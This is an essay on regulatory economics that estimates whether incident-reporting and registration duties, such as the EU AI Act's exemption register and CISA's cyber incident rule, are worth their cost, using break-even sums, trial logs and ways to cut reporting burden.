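The database will exist anyway for high-risk systems, so most of the extra running cost would be staff time. One full-time official, at the €70,000 a year the Commission assumed for its cybersecurity portal, would bring the total cost to €218,500. If 10% of the 1,485 providers claim the exemption wrongly and the official catches one in ten of those, that is about 15 mistakes caught a year. Each catch would have to be worth about €14,700 to cover that cost.

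The Commission estimates that a provider, once caught, also has to spend up to about €10,000 to meet the Act's requirements. Catching a provider therefore has to prevent roughly €25,000 of harm to justify the cost. Software that ranks applicants for a large employer could do that much harm, even though a job one applicant loses usually goes to another, but a tool that a small firm uses to sort 50 CVs a year probably couldn't.

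The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the official found half the mistakes, catching each one would have to prevent only about €13,000 of harm. If the official found one in a hundred, the figure would be about €157,000. The calculation leaves out the benefit that the register could bring by making providers classify their systems more carefully, as well as the damage to the reputation of providers with harmless products.

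The sum depends on two numbers that national authorities could find out by checking a random sample of a hundred exempted systems. These are how many systems were wrongly classified, and how many of those mistakes an official could have spotted from the register entry alone. The sum doesn't settle whether the Commission was right to propose ending the duty.

### A full estimate for costly duties

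A full value-of-information estimate follows the same steps as the earlier calculation, but with real figures instead of invented ones. It produces a value in euros, preferably as a range, and shows which inputs affect it most. The assessor should start with the value of perfect information, because that figure alone may rule the duty out.

For AI, the hardest inputs to find are the reports' error rates. An assessor could roughly estimate them from past incidents, for example by filling in the proposed form for each of the 2026 breakouts and for some harmless malfunctions. The assessor could then show the forms to officials, without telling them which were which, and ask what they would have done.

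If this work took an economist six months, it would cost about €35,000 at the Commission's staff rate. That is nearly a quarter of what the EU register costs providers in a year, so it would be worth doing only if a break-even analysis had left the decision in real doubt. For the US cyber rule, which costs about €35,000 every hour or two, the expense would be minor. Circular A-4 already matches the amount of analysis to the size of the rule, requiring a formal analysis of uncertainty only for rules with effects above $1 billion a year.

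A long calculation can hide a convenient assumption, such as an enormous loss in a scenario that nobody can check. Circular A-4 suggests identifying "switch points", the values at which a rule stops being worth its cost. If an assessor publishes these and the spreadsheet, a trade association or a safety group can put in its own numbers.

### Trial periods

When nobody can predict how useful reports will be, a government can adopt a reporting duty for a few years and record what happens. The US already does part of this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* explains that OMB approves a collection of information for at most three years, and that to renew the approval, the agency has to evaluate whether it still needs the information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies must also test a collection in a pilot where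 appropriate.

A useful trial needs a log in which the official writes down, before opening each report, what the authority plans to do. After reading the report, the official records whether the plan changed and whether the authority would have learned the same thing elsewhere. Later, the official records how the decision turned out, because a report can change a decision for the worse or mainly to the benefit of the firm that wrote it.

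Suppose the 600 reports in the invented example changed 12 decisions in a year. Filing and reading them cost €840,000, or €70,000 per changed decision. The reviewers can look at the 12 cases and judge whether the changes were worth that much on average, which is much easier than valuing reports that don't exist yet.

Trials are a poor way to measure the value of duties meant to prevent rare disasters. If there is a 10% chance each year that a report will prevent a disaster, a three-year trial will contain no such report about 73% of the time, however valuable the duty is. For these duties, reviewers should also count near misses and run exercises in which officials receive a realistic report of a serious failure.

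Officials and firms could both manipulate a trial. Officials who want to keep a duty may record every report as useful, so an outside auditor should check a sample. Firms that want to end it may send vague reports until the review is over. If the duty continues by default after the review deadline, the department can ignore the review, as UK departments often have. If it lapses by default, a minister who dislikes it can end it by making sure nobody does the review. Having an independent auditor do the review and publish it on a fixed date would reduce both risks.

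### Cutting the cost without losing information

Officials can sometimes improve the balance of costs and benefits without valuing the information, by collecting it more cheaply. They first need to find out where the cost comes from. CISA estimated that organisations would spend about $1.06 billion over the period on reading the rule and working out whether it applied to them, but only $79 million, about 5% of the cost to industry, on the reports themselves. The agency assumed that 12.9 million organisations would read at least part of the rule, though it would cover only 316,244.

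A clearer definition of who has to report could therefore save far more than a shorter form, at no loss to the authority. The same may be true of AI, since many more of the smaller firms in the Commission's survey complained about uncertainty over the law's scope than about bureaucracy.

Another option is to let organisations report an incident only once. American organisations face more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents. The 2022 law lets them skip the report to CISA if they have already given another agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. But Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, report that the proposed rule identified no existing requirement that would qualify. The rule was still not final in September 2026. Business Roundtable, a lobby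 group for chief executives, had asked the agency in its *Comments on 89 Fed. Reg. 23644 (April 4, 2024)* to remove redundant reporting before finishing the rule.

AI regulators can still agree on a common form before their systems diverge too far. Their deadlines differ, but a developer could send every authority the same short notice by the earliest deadline and add the cause later. CISA proposes a similar sequence, with organisations filing what they know within 72 hours and adding to it as they learn more. The main drawback of single filing is that it puts many sensitive reports in one place. Fein and colleagues report that participants at CISA's public meetings raised this concern about details of unfixed security flaws.

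Governments can also exempt some firms or incidents, though this usually loses information. CISA wants to cover large organisations in every critical sector, partly because large organisations are more likely to notice an attack. Dropping this size criterion would save up to $26.6 million a year. At the public meetings, many participants wanted to drop it, and several warned that a broad definition of an incident would bring the agency too many low-value reports.

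For AI, company size is a poor guide to a report's value, because a ten-person start-up can sell hiring software to thousands of employers. A threshold based on how many people a system affects, or how badly it could harm them, would save as much while keeping more of the useful reports. Ministries can abuse this method by calling any deletion a simplification. To guard against this, assessors can ask the receiving authority which decisions it could no longer make as well without the deleted information.

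### Whether officials would misuse these methods

A department could invent a benefit figure to justify keeping any form it likes, just as it can invent a cost figure. Governments have responded to this risk for costs by standardising the method and having outsiders review it, and they could do the same for benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, for instance, could criticise an assessment if readers can't trace its benefit estimate to a source, or if the result depends on one unlikely disaster.

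Wishful guessing is a bigger danger in break-even analysis, because officials who know the threshold know what answer they need. An official who learns that the authority must act on 13.5% of reports will easily persuade a colleague to predict 20%. The assessor can reduce this risk by asking the authority for its prediction before calculating the threshold, and publishing both. Reviewers can later compare the prediction with the log.

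Lack of time is a fair reason to skip a full estimate, but a weak reason to skip the quicker methods. In about the time it took to estimate how many firms would save €100 each, the Commission could have asked a few national authorities how they would use the entries.

These methods can help critics of reporting duties as much as supporters. At present, a firm that complains about a pointless form can prove only how long it takes to fill in, and the authority can reply that the information is vital. The authority would find it much harder to dismiss a break-even threshold above 100%, or a log that shows no changed decisions in five years, at least if the duty is aimed at common problems.

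The Cicero Institute wants each agency to have a fixed budget of paperwork hours, so that the agency has to choose which forms to keep. An agency that knew only how many hours each form took would probably start by cutting the longest one. If it also knew which reports had changed its decisions, it could cut the ones it never used.
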